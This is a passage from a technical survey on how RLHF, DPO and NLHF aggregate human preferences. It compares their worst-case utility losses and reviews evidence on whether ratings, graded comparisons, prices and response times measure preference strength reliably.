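With b = 10, the right side is about 2.5u − 0.5v. Let u be a user's utility for the NLHF policy's response, and v the same user's utility for the response of the policy with the highest average utility. The NLHF policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival, including that policy, so the left side is at least zero when averaged over users and responses. This means 2.5 times NLHF's average utility is at least 0.5 times the highest possible average, so NLHF achieves at least a fifth of the highest possible average.

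RLHF can lose about twice as much. Gölz and colleagues proved that the Borda rule's worst-case ratio is at least about b when b is large, and at most K². Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lowered the upper limit to 2K (from 25 to 10 at b = 10). They proved the same limit for the Copeland rule, so taking majority labels first doesn't weaken this guarantee.

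| Method | Worst-case ratio without a KL limit | At b = 10 | Worst-case ratio with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least K | at least 5 | at least K |
| NLHF | K | 5 | K |
| RLHF and DPO | about b for large b, never above 2K | at most 10 | can grow exponentially with b |

Noise also reverses how voting rules compare in the classical setting. With error-free rankings, plurality does as well as any single-winner rule can, while the Borda and Copeland rules have no finite bound. When people choose with Bradley-Terry noise, Borda and Copeland lose at most a factor of 2K, however many responses there are. Plurality's worst-case ratio can grow with the smaller of e^b and m, because similar responses split the first-place votes. Alipour and Goyal also show that picking a random user's favourite can lose a factor that grows with m.

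### When training must stay near the starting model

The last column of the table shows a much larger gap between RLHF and NLHF. An example with b = 10 shows where this gap comes from. There are three possible responses: one excellent, one decent and one niche. One user in 2,000 values the niche response at 1 and the others at 0. Everyone else values the excellent response at 1, the decent one at 0.1 and the niche one at 0.

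The niche response wins 0.055% of its comparisons with the excellent response, thanks to a few devoted supporters, while the decent response wins only 0.037%. When users compare the decent and niche responses directly, they prefer the decent one 73% of the time. But if the excellent response appears in the data 10,000 times as often as either of the others, nearly every label on the decent and niche responses comes from a comparison with the excellent one, so Bradley-Terry training scores the niche response above the decent one.

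This would be harmless if the trained model could always give the excellent response. But suppose the starting model almost never gives it and gives the other two equally often, and a KL limit keeps the trained model too close to the starting model to learn it. Training can then only shift probability between the decent response and the niche one. RLHF shifts it to the niche response, which has an average utility of 0.0005, while the decent response has 0.1, or 200 times as much. NLHF shifts it to the decent response, because the rival policies in its game are under the same KL limit and can't produce the excellent response either.

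Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's loss can grow exponentially with b. If the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently, the loss may have no finite bound. DPO has the same weakness because it is equivalent to RLHF in their analysis. NLHF keeps its guarantee of K in all these cases. The guarantee also holds with the KL penalty that developers use in practice, as long as NLHF is compared only with policies that stay at least as close to the starting model as it does.

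The example depends on annotators spending nearly all their time on a response that the model being trained hardly ever produces. A developer who collects fresh comparisons of her own model's responses avoids most of that mismatch, while one who reuses a public dataset of another model's responses is closer to the example. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the starting model.

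### Different responses for different people

All of these bounds compare a method with the best single policy for everyone. In the example that opened this section, that policy always gives B and averages 0.40. A chatbot that could tell the two groups apart would give A to the majority and B to the minority, for an average of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70. Giving everyone the same response therefore loses more average utility here than choosing the wrong single response. To avoid the larger loss, the chatbot only needs to know which response each person prefers, not how strongly they prefer it.

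Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) build on this idea in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Chatbots with user accounts often have some information about who is asking, such as settings and saved memories. A developer could train a separate policy for each group, but a user who belongs to several groups can receive only one response. Their algorithm keeps one policy per group, blends the policies of all the groups a user belongs to, and updates each of those policies after that user's comparison.

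With enough data, the ratio is at most K in every group at once, even when groups overlap and each user gives only one comparison. The number of users needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups need more data. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the KL limit allows the policy to give them that response, the group's ratio approaches 1.

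### Worst cases and ordinary data

Brodkey and colleagues also measured losses on real ratings of four coffees from the Great American Coffee Taste Test. Their main analysis used 3,369 of the thousands of people who took part. They treated the ratings as utilities and gave each algorithm one simulated comparison per person in the training set. Then they measured average utility in six overlapping groups, including everyone, people with coffee expertise and people who work from home. The simulated choices contained no errors, so b was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee about average utility.

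The actual losses were small. In the group that fared worst, the best achievable average utility was 1.28 times the average under NLHF and 1.08 times the average under the groupwise algorithm. Serving the four coffees at random gave a ratio of 1.12, better than NLHF's, because NLHF raised the average for the whole population but lowered it for several groups.

In a companion study, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The ratios were 1.36 for NLHF, 1.07 for the groupwise algorithm and 1.74 for a random answer, partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

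These figures show that losses on ordinary data can be far below the worst case, but chatbot users may lose more. A KL limit stopped both the trained policies and the benchmark from always serving a single option, so the ratios don't measure how much a policy without that limit could lose. The calculation also treats one point on the rating scale as the same amount of utility for everyone.

A worst-case bound describes the least favourable population that the assumptions allow, but does not estimate how often such a population occurs. Ebadian and colleagues observe that real preferences often have a structure that rules out the hardest examples, and that when there are few options, the exact losses are well below those given by the general formulas. They give a fast method for finding the choice with the smallest worst-case loss for a particular set of rankings. A developer could use it to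 learn how much uncertainty remains given her data, instead of relying on a bound for all possible data.

Gölz and colleagues' bounds also depend on b, which is very sensitive to how often users make rare mistakes. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a user might pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, which makes b about 4.6 and K about 2.34. They call this a reasonable worst-case guarantee, although it only ensures that NLHF reaches 43% of the best average utility. If users made that mistake once in 10,000 choices, K would be 4.6. Their model also treats each prompt separately, so K leaves out any loss from trading one prompt against another.

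### More answers from each person

When a developer pools one comparison from each of many users, she can't see which choices the same user would make. If she could ask one user the same questions many times, she could work out that user's differences in utility from how often the user chose each response, because b is known in the model. She could then average these differences over users and find the best response, which gives a ratio of 1. In practice, people may remember their first answer and repeat it, in which case asking again adds no information.

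Even two different comparisons per user provide some of the missing information. In the coin-flip population with a 4.8% minority, suppose each user compares the special response with two others and makes the two choices independently. The special response wins both comparisons 26.2% of the time, while an ordinary response compared with two other ordinary ones wins both 25% of the time. The difference comes from the minority, whose members pick the special response both times, and a developer with thousands of users could detect it. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under certain assumptions about the structure of utilities, two comparisons per person are enough to determine how preferences vary across the population.

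Ordinary training can't use this information because it discards the record of which labels came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues prove that K remains a lower bound for RLHF and NLHF no matter how many comparisons each user gives. The same is true of any rule that, when one response loses to every other, gives that response no more than an equal share of the probability.

### A few questions about strength

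A developer can also ask about strength of preference directly, and she doesn't need a number for every response. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019), by Georgios Amanatidis and colleagues, studies rules that combine each person's ranking with a limited number of questions about utility. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), a survey, lists the main results for m options:

| Questions per person | Worst-case ratio |
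|---|---|
| None, always picking a single winner | order m² |
| One | order m |
| A number proportional to log m | order √m |
| A number proportional to log² m | constant |

So few questions are enough because the developer can use binary search. Suppose a user has ranked 1,000 responses and says how much her favourite is worth. The developer looks for the point in the ranking where the value drops below half of that. This takes about ten questions, since each answer halves the part of the ranking left to search. Ten such searches, for a half, a quarter and so on down to about a thousandth, take about 100 questions. The developer then knows every response's value to within a factor of 2, except for responses worth too little to matter much. If the developer does this for every user, rounds each value down and picks the response with the highest total across users, that response's average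 utility is at least a third of the best possible.

The searches save effort only when the list is long. With eight responses, three searches of three questions each take more effort than asking for all eight values. Few annotators would rank 1,000 responses to one prompt, so the result is most useful when a developer can predict most of a person's ranking from other data. The guarantees also assume that people answer accurately and on a common scale.

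### Response times

The time someone takes to choose may reveal how strongly they prefer one option, without any extra questions. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. In it, a person's evidence drifts towards one option at a speed equal to the difference in utility, with random jitter, and the person chooses when the evidence reaches a threshold. If we ignore the time taken, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with b equal to twice the threshold.

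People choose faster when their preferences are stronger. In the example with b = 10, the 60% who prefer A have half as much at stake as the 40% who prefer B, and the model predicts that they take about twice as long to decide. This difference in stakes shows up in response times but not in vote shares.

Echenique and colleagues count each choice as +1 or −1 and multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time. They derive the weights so that the result equals the difference in utility on average. They estimate the threshold from the pattern of very fast decisions. The formula is correct on average for every user, so it is also correct for any mixture of users. In the example, the average would approach 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.10, which correctly favours B, even if every user were anonymous and chose only once. With response times, the worst-case ratio falls to 1.

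In simulations, the error of a method that used only choices eventually stopped shrinking as data was added, while the new method's error kept falling. The researchers also tested both methods on data from 98 people who chose between a small reward today and a larger one up to a year later. They measured how closely each method's estimated weights on money and delay matched the participants' average weights, with 1 as a perfect match. From 5,000 anonymous choices, the new method scored about 0.998, while the choice-only method levelled off at about 0.994. Both scores are so high that this dataset left little room for improvement. The participants' average weights came from Bradley-Terry fits to their own choices, so the test can't show whether those fits measure utility correctly.

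The method requires all users to share one threshold. A cautious person waits for more evidence and so chooses more slowly and more consistently, and the method would somewhat underestimate the strength of that person's preferences. The time users take to choose between chatbot responses also depends on length, because a long answer takes longer to read whether or not the reader likes it. Echenique and colleagues discuss corrections for both problems, but their participants compared two sums of money and a delay, which takes almost no reading. Standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, so nobody can run the same test on them.

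## Whether people can report strength reliably

Asking people a few questions about strength of preference could remove most of the loss in average utility, but only if they answer accurately. Accuracy depends heavily on how the developer asks, and different question formats also produce different kinds of scale.

| Format | What the answers can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Likert rating of one response | Order of responses | The steps may differ in size |
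| Score out of 100, often on a slider | Order, and differences if the person uses the scale evenly | People often give the same response different scores |
| Graded comparison | Rough order of the differences between responses | "Much better" may change its meaning from prompt to prompt |
| Stated willingness to pay | Size of differences, in one unit for all prompts | Nobody actually pays, and a dollar matters more to some people |
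| Choice between lotteries | Size of differences | People must weigh probabilities correctly |
| Response time | Order of the differences, for one person on similar tasks | Long texts and slow readers also take time |
| Agreement between annotators | Order of the differences, if tastes are alike | Everyone agrees on every obvious choice |

### What an average rating means

Suppose two models each answer two prompts, and an annotator rates the answers from 1 to 5. The first model gets 3 and 3, and the second gets 2 and 5, so the second has the higher mean rating, 3.5 against 3. But if the annotator's utilities for the five grades are 1, 2, 3, 3.2 and 3.5, the first model has the higher mean utility, 3 against 2.75, even though the ratings are the same.

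The second model is better only if the step from 3 to 5 is bigger than the step from 2 to 3, and the ratings don't record the size of either step. This problem doesn't arise if one model's ratings, sorted from lowest to highest, are never below the other's. For example, if one model is rated 3 and 5 and the other 2 and 5, no relabelling that keeps the ratings in order can reverse the result.

People may also ignore most of the scale. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) began by rating peer reviewers' questions from 1 to 5 on effort, evidence and grounding in the paper under review. After a quarter of the annotations, more than 85% of the ratings were 1s or 5s, and they switched to yes-or-no labels. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers did the rating themselves. But the questions may really have been of two kinds. In the later yes-or-no study, human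 reviewers' questions averaged 1.57 out of 3, while one language model's averaged 0.05. Either way, ratings that cluster at the ends of the scale contain little more information than yes-or-no labels.

A finer scale lets people express strength in more detail, but it also gives them more room to be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses out of 100. In 19.9% of the 683 cases where the same annotator had scored two nearly identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator scored the same stock reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

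The researchers then examined 44 cases in which the same prompt and response received different scores. They attributed 25 to "non-attitudes", answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 to preferences that people had constructed on the spot. The scores differed by 35 points on average, but that isn't a typical error, because the researchers had selected the cases for being inconsistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators' errors are not random, so adding more annotators would not necessarily cancel them out. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, the less consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The way consistency is measured may explain part of the gap in ratings, because someone who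 rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But wording clearly mattered to some people. For example, one annotator rated a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a rephrased version 0.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated the same pairs again after a long delay, in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point. However, one point is a quarter of the scale's range, so a move of that size would count as an inconsistency by Ghafouri and colleagues' standard. Annotators also agreed with themselves much better than with each other. For similarity of meaning, agreement between annotators was 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would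 produce.

### Why developers settled on comparisons

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents by having people compare short video clips of their behaviour. This was an early form of RLHF, and later work kept using comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum, who want developers to reconsider this choice, say researchers avoided numerical feedback because they worried about noise, poor calibration and the mental effort of scoring. Annotators often didn't know what number to give for an example's success, even on a short scale.

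Recent studies that collect both kinds of judgement from the same experts mostly support that choice. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each category of painting. Each expert rated the paintings in a category from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs, on five qualities such as composition and brush technique. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured how well the experts' rankings matched, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparisons produced higher agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the advantage remained when the researchers used equal numbers of judgements.

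The gap was wider among the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The study used a language model to produce work at three levels of quality for each of 30 legal tasks. Lawyers from one pool then either compared two pieces of work or scored one against a rubric, a list of specific points to reward or penalise. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores, and comparisons took less than half the time. With only three pieces of work per task, though, swapping two of them in the ranking changes the correlation a lot. The gap was smaller on a win rate calculated from individual judgements, which was 0.669 for comparisons and 0.542 for rubric scores. Because the lawyers using the rubric scored points listed in advance, the study also doesn't show how they would have done with an overall rating.

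*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found that comparisons were faster than ratings and more consistent between raters, even after the ratings were converted into comparisons.

In all three studies, a format does well if it puts things in the right order. Comparisons are designed to do that, so none of the studies shows that they measure strength. The painting study also gives a reason to keep ratings. Its experts only compared paintings within a category, so the comparisons couldn't show whether a good landscape was better than a good flower painting. The researchers put all the categories on one scale by using the ratings of paintings on which the experts closely agreed. A developer who needs one unit for all prompts has much the same problem.

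Comparisons can be unreliable too. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), 20 graduate-level annotators compared responses to 50 questions, and they often contradicted themselves or gave cyclic preferences when the responses were complex and of high quality. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) tested whether ratings match comparisons by converting ratings of two responses into a preference and checking it against a direct comparison of the same two. According to Zhao, Lin and colleagues, this line of work found that the two methods gave conflicting preferences on a substantial fraction of items, even when the same annotators did both.

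### "Slightly better" and "much better"

Graded comparisons are a compromise between ratings and plain choices. In principle, if someone can say which of any two differences in utility is larger, and there are enough closely spaced options, her answers determine her utilities up to a choice of zero and unit. Kaufmann and colleagues trace this result to Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet in 1955. Purely ordinal judgements can therefore produce a full interval scale, provided they are judgements about differences. Labels with two or three grades sort the differences only roughly, because they don't rank differences that get the same grade.

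*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested reliability directly by having ten participants judge the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart. The responses answered questions from the participants' own ChatGPT histories, and the participants chose from "much better", "slightly better" and "about the same". In the second round, they could not see their earlier answers.

| First label | Same response preferred three days later | Share |
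|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Although these people were judging answers to their own questions, about a third of the time they didn't prefer the same response the second time. The researchers considered the "slightly better" labels too inconsistent and tested their models only on the "much better" ones. But the sample is small, and a gap this large would appear about one time in six even if the two kinds of label were equally reliable. The 58.6% is also further above chance than it looks, because answering "about the same" the second time counted as inconsistent.

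The table gives some support to the view that choices already reveal strength. Suppose a person picks a given one of two responses with probability p each time, independently. Her two choices then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Ignoring ties, agreement of 73.9% corresponds to a p of about 85%, and agreement of 58.6% to about 71%. In log-odds, these are 1.7 and 0.9. In this small sample, people chose more consistently when they reported a stronger preference, and "much better" marked a difference about twice as large. The study doesn't report how often a pair graded "much better" got the same grade the second time, which is what a developer would most like to know before training on the grades.

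A much larger dataset shows a similar pattern. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) studied HelpSteer3, in which several annotators grade how much better one response in each pair is, from 1 (slightly) to 3. They set aside one annotator's vote, kept the pair only if all the others preferred the same response, and checked whether the vote they had set aside agreed. It agreed 96.35% of the time when the others' average grade was 1.5 or less, and 100% of the time when their average was higher.

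Exact agreement in 3,929 votes is implausible for human annotators. Someone may have cleaned the data by removing votes that were far from the rest. For instance, if no two votes on a pair could be more than two points apart, an annotator could contradict the others only when they had all said "slightly better", which would produce this pattern. Even if the result is real, it applies only to pairs on which the other annotators agreed. Khorasani and colleagues say that it doesn't show that the grades are equally spaced, and that it can't distinguish a larger difference in utility from a clearer one.

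They also describe when "much better" would mean the same thing on every prompt. An annotator might say "much better" whenever the difference she feels between two responses passes a threshold. If the threshold is the same on every prompt, the labels put all the differences on one rough scale. If it can vary freely between prompts, the same labels fit any rescaling of the differences on each prompt, so they can't be used to compare differences across prompts. An annotator who judges each response by the standards of its kind would be using the words normally, but she could still say "much better" both for making a dose safe and for making a limerick rhyme.

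### Signs that people give without being asked

Researchers can estimate preference strength from response times or agreement between annotators, without asking annotators to report it. MultiPref is one of the few preference datasets that record response times, and it includes four annotations for each pair. Kaufmann and colleagues assume that a faster choice means a stronger preference, but they compare choices only within each annotator because some people read faster than others. Even with this restriction, response times didn't help when they trained reward models. Agreement between annotators did help, and stated strength made little difference.

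Response times may have failed as an indirect signal because of how MultiPref works. The recorded time included the time annotators spent stating how strong their preference was, judging the responses on several qualities and justifying their choices. Asking annotators directly for more information can therefore spoil the signal from their response times.

Agreement among annotators is a cleaner measure of preference strength, but a coarse one. With four annotators and no ties, a pair of responses can split only 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2. All four will reject a response for a spelling mistake if the two are otherwise identical, and all four will reject one for dangerous medical advice, so both pairs split 4–0 even though the second preference is much stronger. A 2–2 split could mean that no annotator cares which response is chosen, or that two strongly prefer each one.

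### Twenty-five thousand prices

Whitfill and Slocum tried to get around these problems by measuring strength in money. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains more than 25,000 judgements on pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. Five labellers said how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. They reported informally that each item took 6–10% longer when they named a price than when they only chose a response. If that is right, the cost of labelling is a poor reason not to collect preference strength.

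Whitfill and Slocum put the labellers on a common scale by dividing each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, so a labeller whose amounts typically vary by $10 has the same influence as one whose amounts vary by $1. Their uniqueness theorem allows a developer to multiply all the scores by one constant. Using a different constant for each labeller also requires assuming that labellers differ in how they use money, and not in how much they care or how important their prompts happened to be.

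The researchers checked the quality of the data in three ways, none very demanding. First, they looked at the distribution of the rescaled amounts. It has a single peak and thin tails, which they took as a sign that combining the labellers' data had caused no visible problems. But the rescaling had already given every labeller's amounts the same spread. Five labellers who completely disagreed about which improvements mattered could still produce five similar bell curves, and the combined distribution would look just as smooth.

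Whitfill and Slocum also treat the shape of this curve as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, because it is more sharply peaked than a logistic distribution. But the model restricts only the noise in choices, not the spread of strengths. If every pair in a dataset had a strength of exactly 1, the distribution of strengths would be a single spike, and the better response could still win 73% of the time, as the model predicts.

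The paper then gives two examples drawn at random from the high and low ends. The low-priced pair, with a rescaled price of 0.13, has two acceptable explanations of the term "nuclear family". The high-priced pair, at 6.34, is about common data structures in programming. The better response lists several, and the worse one is just "#NAME?". The prices are in a sensible order. But spreadsheets show "#NAME?" when they can't interpret a formula, so the worse response may well be a damaged cell rather than something a chatbot wrote. Ordinary labels already handle a choice between an answer and an error message, so a fluent answer with a serious mistake would have been a better example.

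In the last check, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the prices and another on plain choices, then compared both models' score differences with the prices of held-out pairs. The model trained on prices had a 55.92% smaller squared error than the one trained on choices. They argue that the two errors would be similar if the prices were only noise or if Bradley-Terry already captured strength.

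A model trained on prices can predict prices with much less error than a model trained on choices, even if the prices contain no information about strength. The first model learns to predict amounts in the same unit as the test, while the second model's scores are in an arbitrary unit. Suppose labellers knew which response was better but tossed a coin to decide whether to write 1 or 3. A model trained on these prices would learn to predict 2 for every pair, with an average squared error of 1. A model trained on the choices might put the better response ahead by 5 every time, with an average squared error of 10. The first model's error would then be 90% smaller. A fairer test would rescale the second model's scores to fit the prices as well as possible, or compare how well each model's scores correlate with the prices.

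None of these checks measures whether a labeller gives the same pair the same price twice, or whether two labellers give it similar prices. Those are the obvious tests, and they would be easy to run with five labellers. Better evidence that the prices are meaningful comes from a separate experiment, in which labellers' prices on individual prompts helped predict which of two whole models they preferred.

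### Money that nobody pays

The labellers did not actually pay, and people tend to name larger amounts when they don't have to pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that real payments would be ideal. They describe willingness to pay as a well-validated method, though one of the papers they cite for this is a meta-analysis of hypothetical bias.

Exaggeration distorts comparisons when labellers inflate some prices more than others. If everyone exaggerated every price by 30%, only the unit would change. But suppose a medical correction is worth $3 to a labeller and five style improvements are worth $1 each, so the style improvements are worth more in total. If she prices style honestly but writes $6 for the correction because she feels a responsible person should pay more for safety, the correction will be valued above all five style improvements combined.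 Labellers are also mostly pricing answers to strangers' questions, which makes it easier to give the amount that sounds right.

Wealth also distorts reported strength. Two people who would benefit equally from a better answer may offer $10 and $1 for it because one has far more to spend. Dividing by each labeller's standard deviation corrects for this, but it also removes any real difference in how much the two people care, and researchers can't tell from the data which difference they have removed.

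Even for one person, the assumption that every dollar adds the same utility is safest when the amounts are small. Someone might pay ten cents to fix a spelling mistake and twenty cents to fix two. She might pay everything she has to avoid a fatal dose, but she could not pay more. Prices therefore reach a ceiling when the stakes are highest, as choice frequencies do, although the ceiling on prices is much higher.

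Ghafouri and colleagues note that people sometimes choose A over B but give B the higher number. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published the classic experiments on this in 1971, using gambles as the options and prices as the numbers. If the same thing happens with chatbot responses, a developer who collects both choices and numbers will have to decide which to believe.

Lotteries would avoid money, and Whitfill and Slocum suggest them for future work. A developer could apply Ramsey's method across prompts by offering a labeller either a guaranteed spelling fix or a small chance of the medical correction. Her wealth wouldn't matter, and her answer would directly give the exchange rate between the two prompts. But if the medical correction is worth 500 times as much, she should be indifferent when its chance is 1 in 500, and her answer would be useful only if she could distinguish that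 from a 1 in 1,000 chance.

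## Whether graded labels make better reward models

Developers often collect graded comparisons and then discard the grades. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, describe how Llama 3's annotators, for example, chose among four grades from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Meta's developers merged the top two grades and discarded pairs with either of the bottom two. To keep the grades, a developer needs a training loss that uses them and must decide what number to assign to "much better".

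### Margins, weights and soft labels

Let s be the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The plain Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(s), does not depend on the grade. *Llama 2* (2023) introduced a version that subtracts a margin g from s, with g = 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better" or unsure. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies the whole loss by the grade. A soft label replaces the grade with a probability p that the chosen response is better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces this use of soft labels to Apple's language models and gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values of p for four grades.

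The table shows each loss applied to a pair with the top grade. The "push" is the rate at which the loss falls as s grows, so it measures how strongly training widens the gap.

| Loss | Formula | Loss at s = 1 | Push at s = 1 | Push at s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −log σ(s) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| Margin, g = 3 | −log σ(s − g) | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Scaled, g = 3 | −g · log σ(s) | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
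| Soft label, p = 0.95 | −p · log σ(s) − (1 − p) · log σ(−s) | 0.36 | 0.22 | −0.04 |

When the two responses' scores differ by 1, the margin and the scaled loss both push them apart about three times as hard as the plain loss does. At a gap of 5, the margin still pushes them apart, while the soft label pulls them back together. The loss for a soft label of 0.95 is lowest at a gap of 2.94, where the Bradley-Terry model predicts a 95% win rate. The other three soft labels correspond to gaps of 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, so the target gap for the top grade is 4.8 times the one for the bottom grade. The developer chose that ratio without confirmation from annotators, and the margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 are a similar guess.

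The scaled loss changes how much each pair counts, without setting a target for the gap. Multiplying a pair's loss by 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times in the dataset. This changes the result only when pairs conflict, as they do when people disagree. In the earlier example, 60% of users gain 0.5 from response A and 40% gain 1 from response B, so A wins the vote although B has the higher average utility. If the majority's labels had a weight of 1 and the minority's a weight of 2, B would win by 0.8 to 0.6. The scaled loss can therefore turn a count of votes into something closer to a sum of utilities, provided people use the grades in the same way.

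### Small gains on benchmarks

In the *Llama 2* experiments, the margin made the reward model more accurate on pairs with clearly different responses, and a larger margin helped more. It also pushed the scores towards two extremes, leaving few in between. This is a drawback for a method meant to capture strength of preference, because intermediate strengths need intermediate scores.

Wang and colleagues compared the losses on the same data. Three to five annotators graded each pair of responses from "slightly better" to "much better" and could not call a tie. The researchers trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each have a known better response. The score is the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over four categories.

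The same annotators had also rated each response on a five-point scale. This let the researchers train a model to predict ratings and compare it with models trained on preferences. They then tried starting preference training from the rating model.

| Training | Starting from the language model | Starting from the rating model |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 | – |
| Preferences, plain loss | 91.5 | 92.7 |
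| Preferences, margin loss | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Preferences, scaled loss | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Reward models trained on the ratings did as well as those trained on the preferences, though developers generally favour comparisons. The two kinds of label agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference grade and the difference in ratings. But when two responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues report that turning ratings into preferences gave lacklustre results in early tests, and that training on both kinds of label gave the best score.

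Rating models have another advantage that RewardBench doesn't measure. Their scores offer a rough common scale across prompts, if annotators apply the same standard to each. A rating model mostly gives scores from 0 to 4, and each number has a stated meaning, such as 4 for "perfectly helpful", so a developer can discard every response below 2, whatever the prompt. The best preference model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65, which are meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

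The scaled loss beat the plain loss by about 1 point from either starting point, but these are single results without error bars. When training started from the language model, the scaled loss gained 3.2 points on hard chat questions and 2.7 on safety but lost 1.9 on reasoning. When the researchers used the same three losses to train policies with DPO, the Arena-Hard scores were nearly equal, at 52.8 with the plain loss, 52.6 with the margin and 52.9 with the scaled loss.

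With this dataset, the scaled loss also could not protect a minority with strong preferences, because Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar grades for each pair and averaged them. If three annotators slightly preferred one response and two thought the other was much better, the two dissenting grades would be dropped. They also removed pairs whose three remaining grades were too far apart and pairs whose average rounded to zero. They did this to remove noise, and agreement between annotators rose from 0.489 to 0.878 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. But any gain from the grades therefore came from pairs on which people mostly agreed.

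### Grades as a sign of reliability

A grade can improve a reward model even if the size of the preference is irrelevant. In the small repeat study described in the previous section, people stood by their "much better" labels more often than their "slightly better" ones. To judge only which response is better from independent votes like these, one should weight each vote by its log-odds of being right, which would give a "much better" about twice the weight of a "slightly better". The scaled loss weights labels in a similar way, so its gain on RewardBench could come entirely from giving less weight to unreliable labels.

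In Liu and colleagues' theory, grades help only by reducing noise. They treat each grade as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer the response, so "slightly better" might stand for 75%, and they suggest telling annotators this in the instructions. They assume only that the labels are right on average. If 80% of people prefer a response, the numbers attached to its labels must average 0.8, whether annotators have two options or five.

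Under this assumption, graded and binary labels have the same expected loss for every reward model. With unlimited data, both would lead to the same scores, so the grades contain no extra information about preference strength. They help because each label is less noisy. For a response that 80% of people prefer, a binary label is 1 with probability 0.8, which gives a variance of 0.16. If annotators can also declare a tie, worth 0.5, the labels could be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.8, but the variance is 0.06, so it takes fewer than half as many labels to estimate the share equally well.

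Liu and colleagues prove the general version of this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. Finer labels never raise this complexity, so they never weaken the standard guarantee on how well a trained model will perform on new data.

One test of the theory used labels simulated by a large reward model. On RewardBench, a small Llama model scored 76.7% with binary labels, 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. The exact probabilities gave 81.9%, so five levels captured most of the possible gain. The simulated annotators met the theory's assumption by construction, but real annotators would have to guess what share of the population agrees with them, and their errors might not cancel out.

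This theory also can't distinguish the medical correction from the spelling fix. Nearly 100% of people prefer each of them, so both should get the top grade. "Much better" here means that almost everyone agrees, regardless of how much is at stake.

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues mixed ties into the training data while keeping the total number of pairs the same. With no ties, a Gemma model's predictions were far too confident, with an average loss of 6.48 against the simulated probabilities. With 25% ties, the loss was 0.60. Its accuracy at ranking RewardBench pairs rose only from 83.2% to 84.9%, and fell back to about its starting level with more ties. The ties mainly regularised the model, keeping it from fitting its training data with extreme scores.

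### Learning what the grades mean

Afsharrad and colleagues object that margins, weights and soft labels all require the developer to make up numbers. They propose estimating the numbers from the labels with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. In their model, an annotator perceives the gap s plus logistic noise. Thresholds divide the number line into intervals, one for each grade, and she reports the grade whose interval contains the value she perceives.

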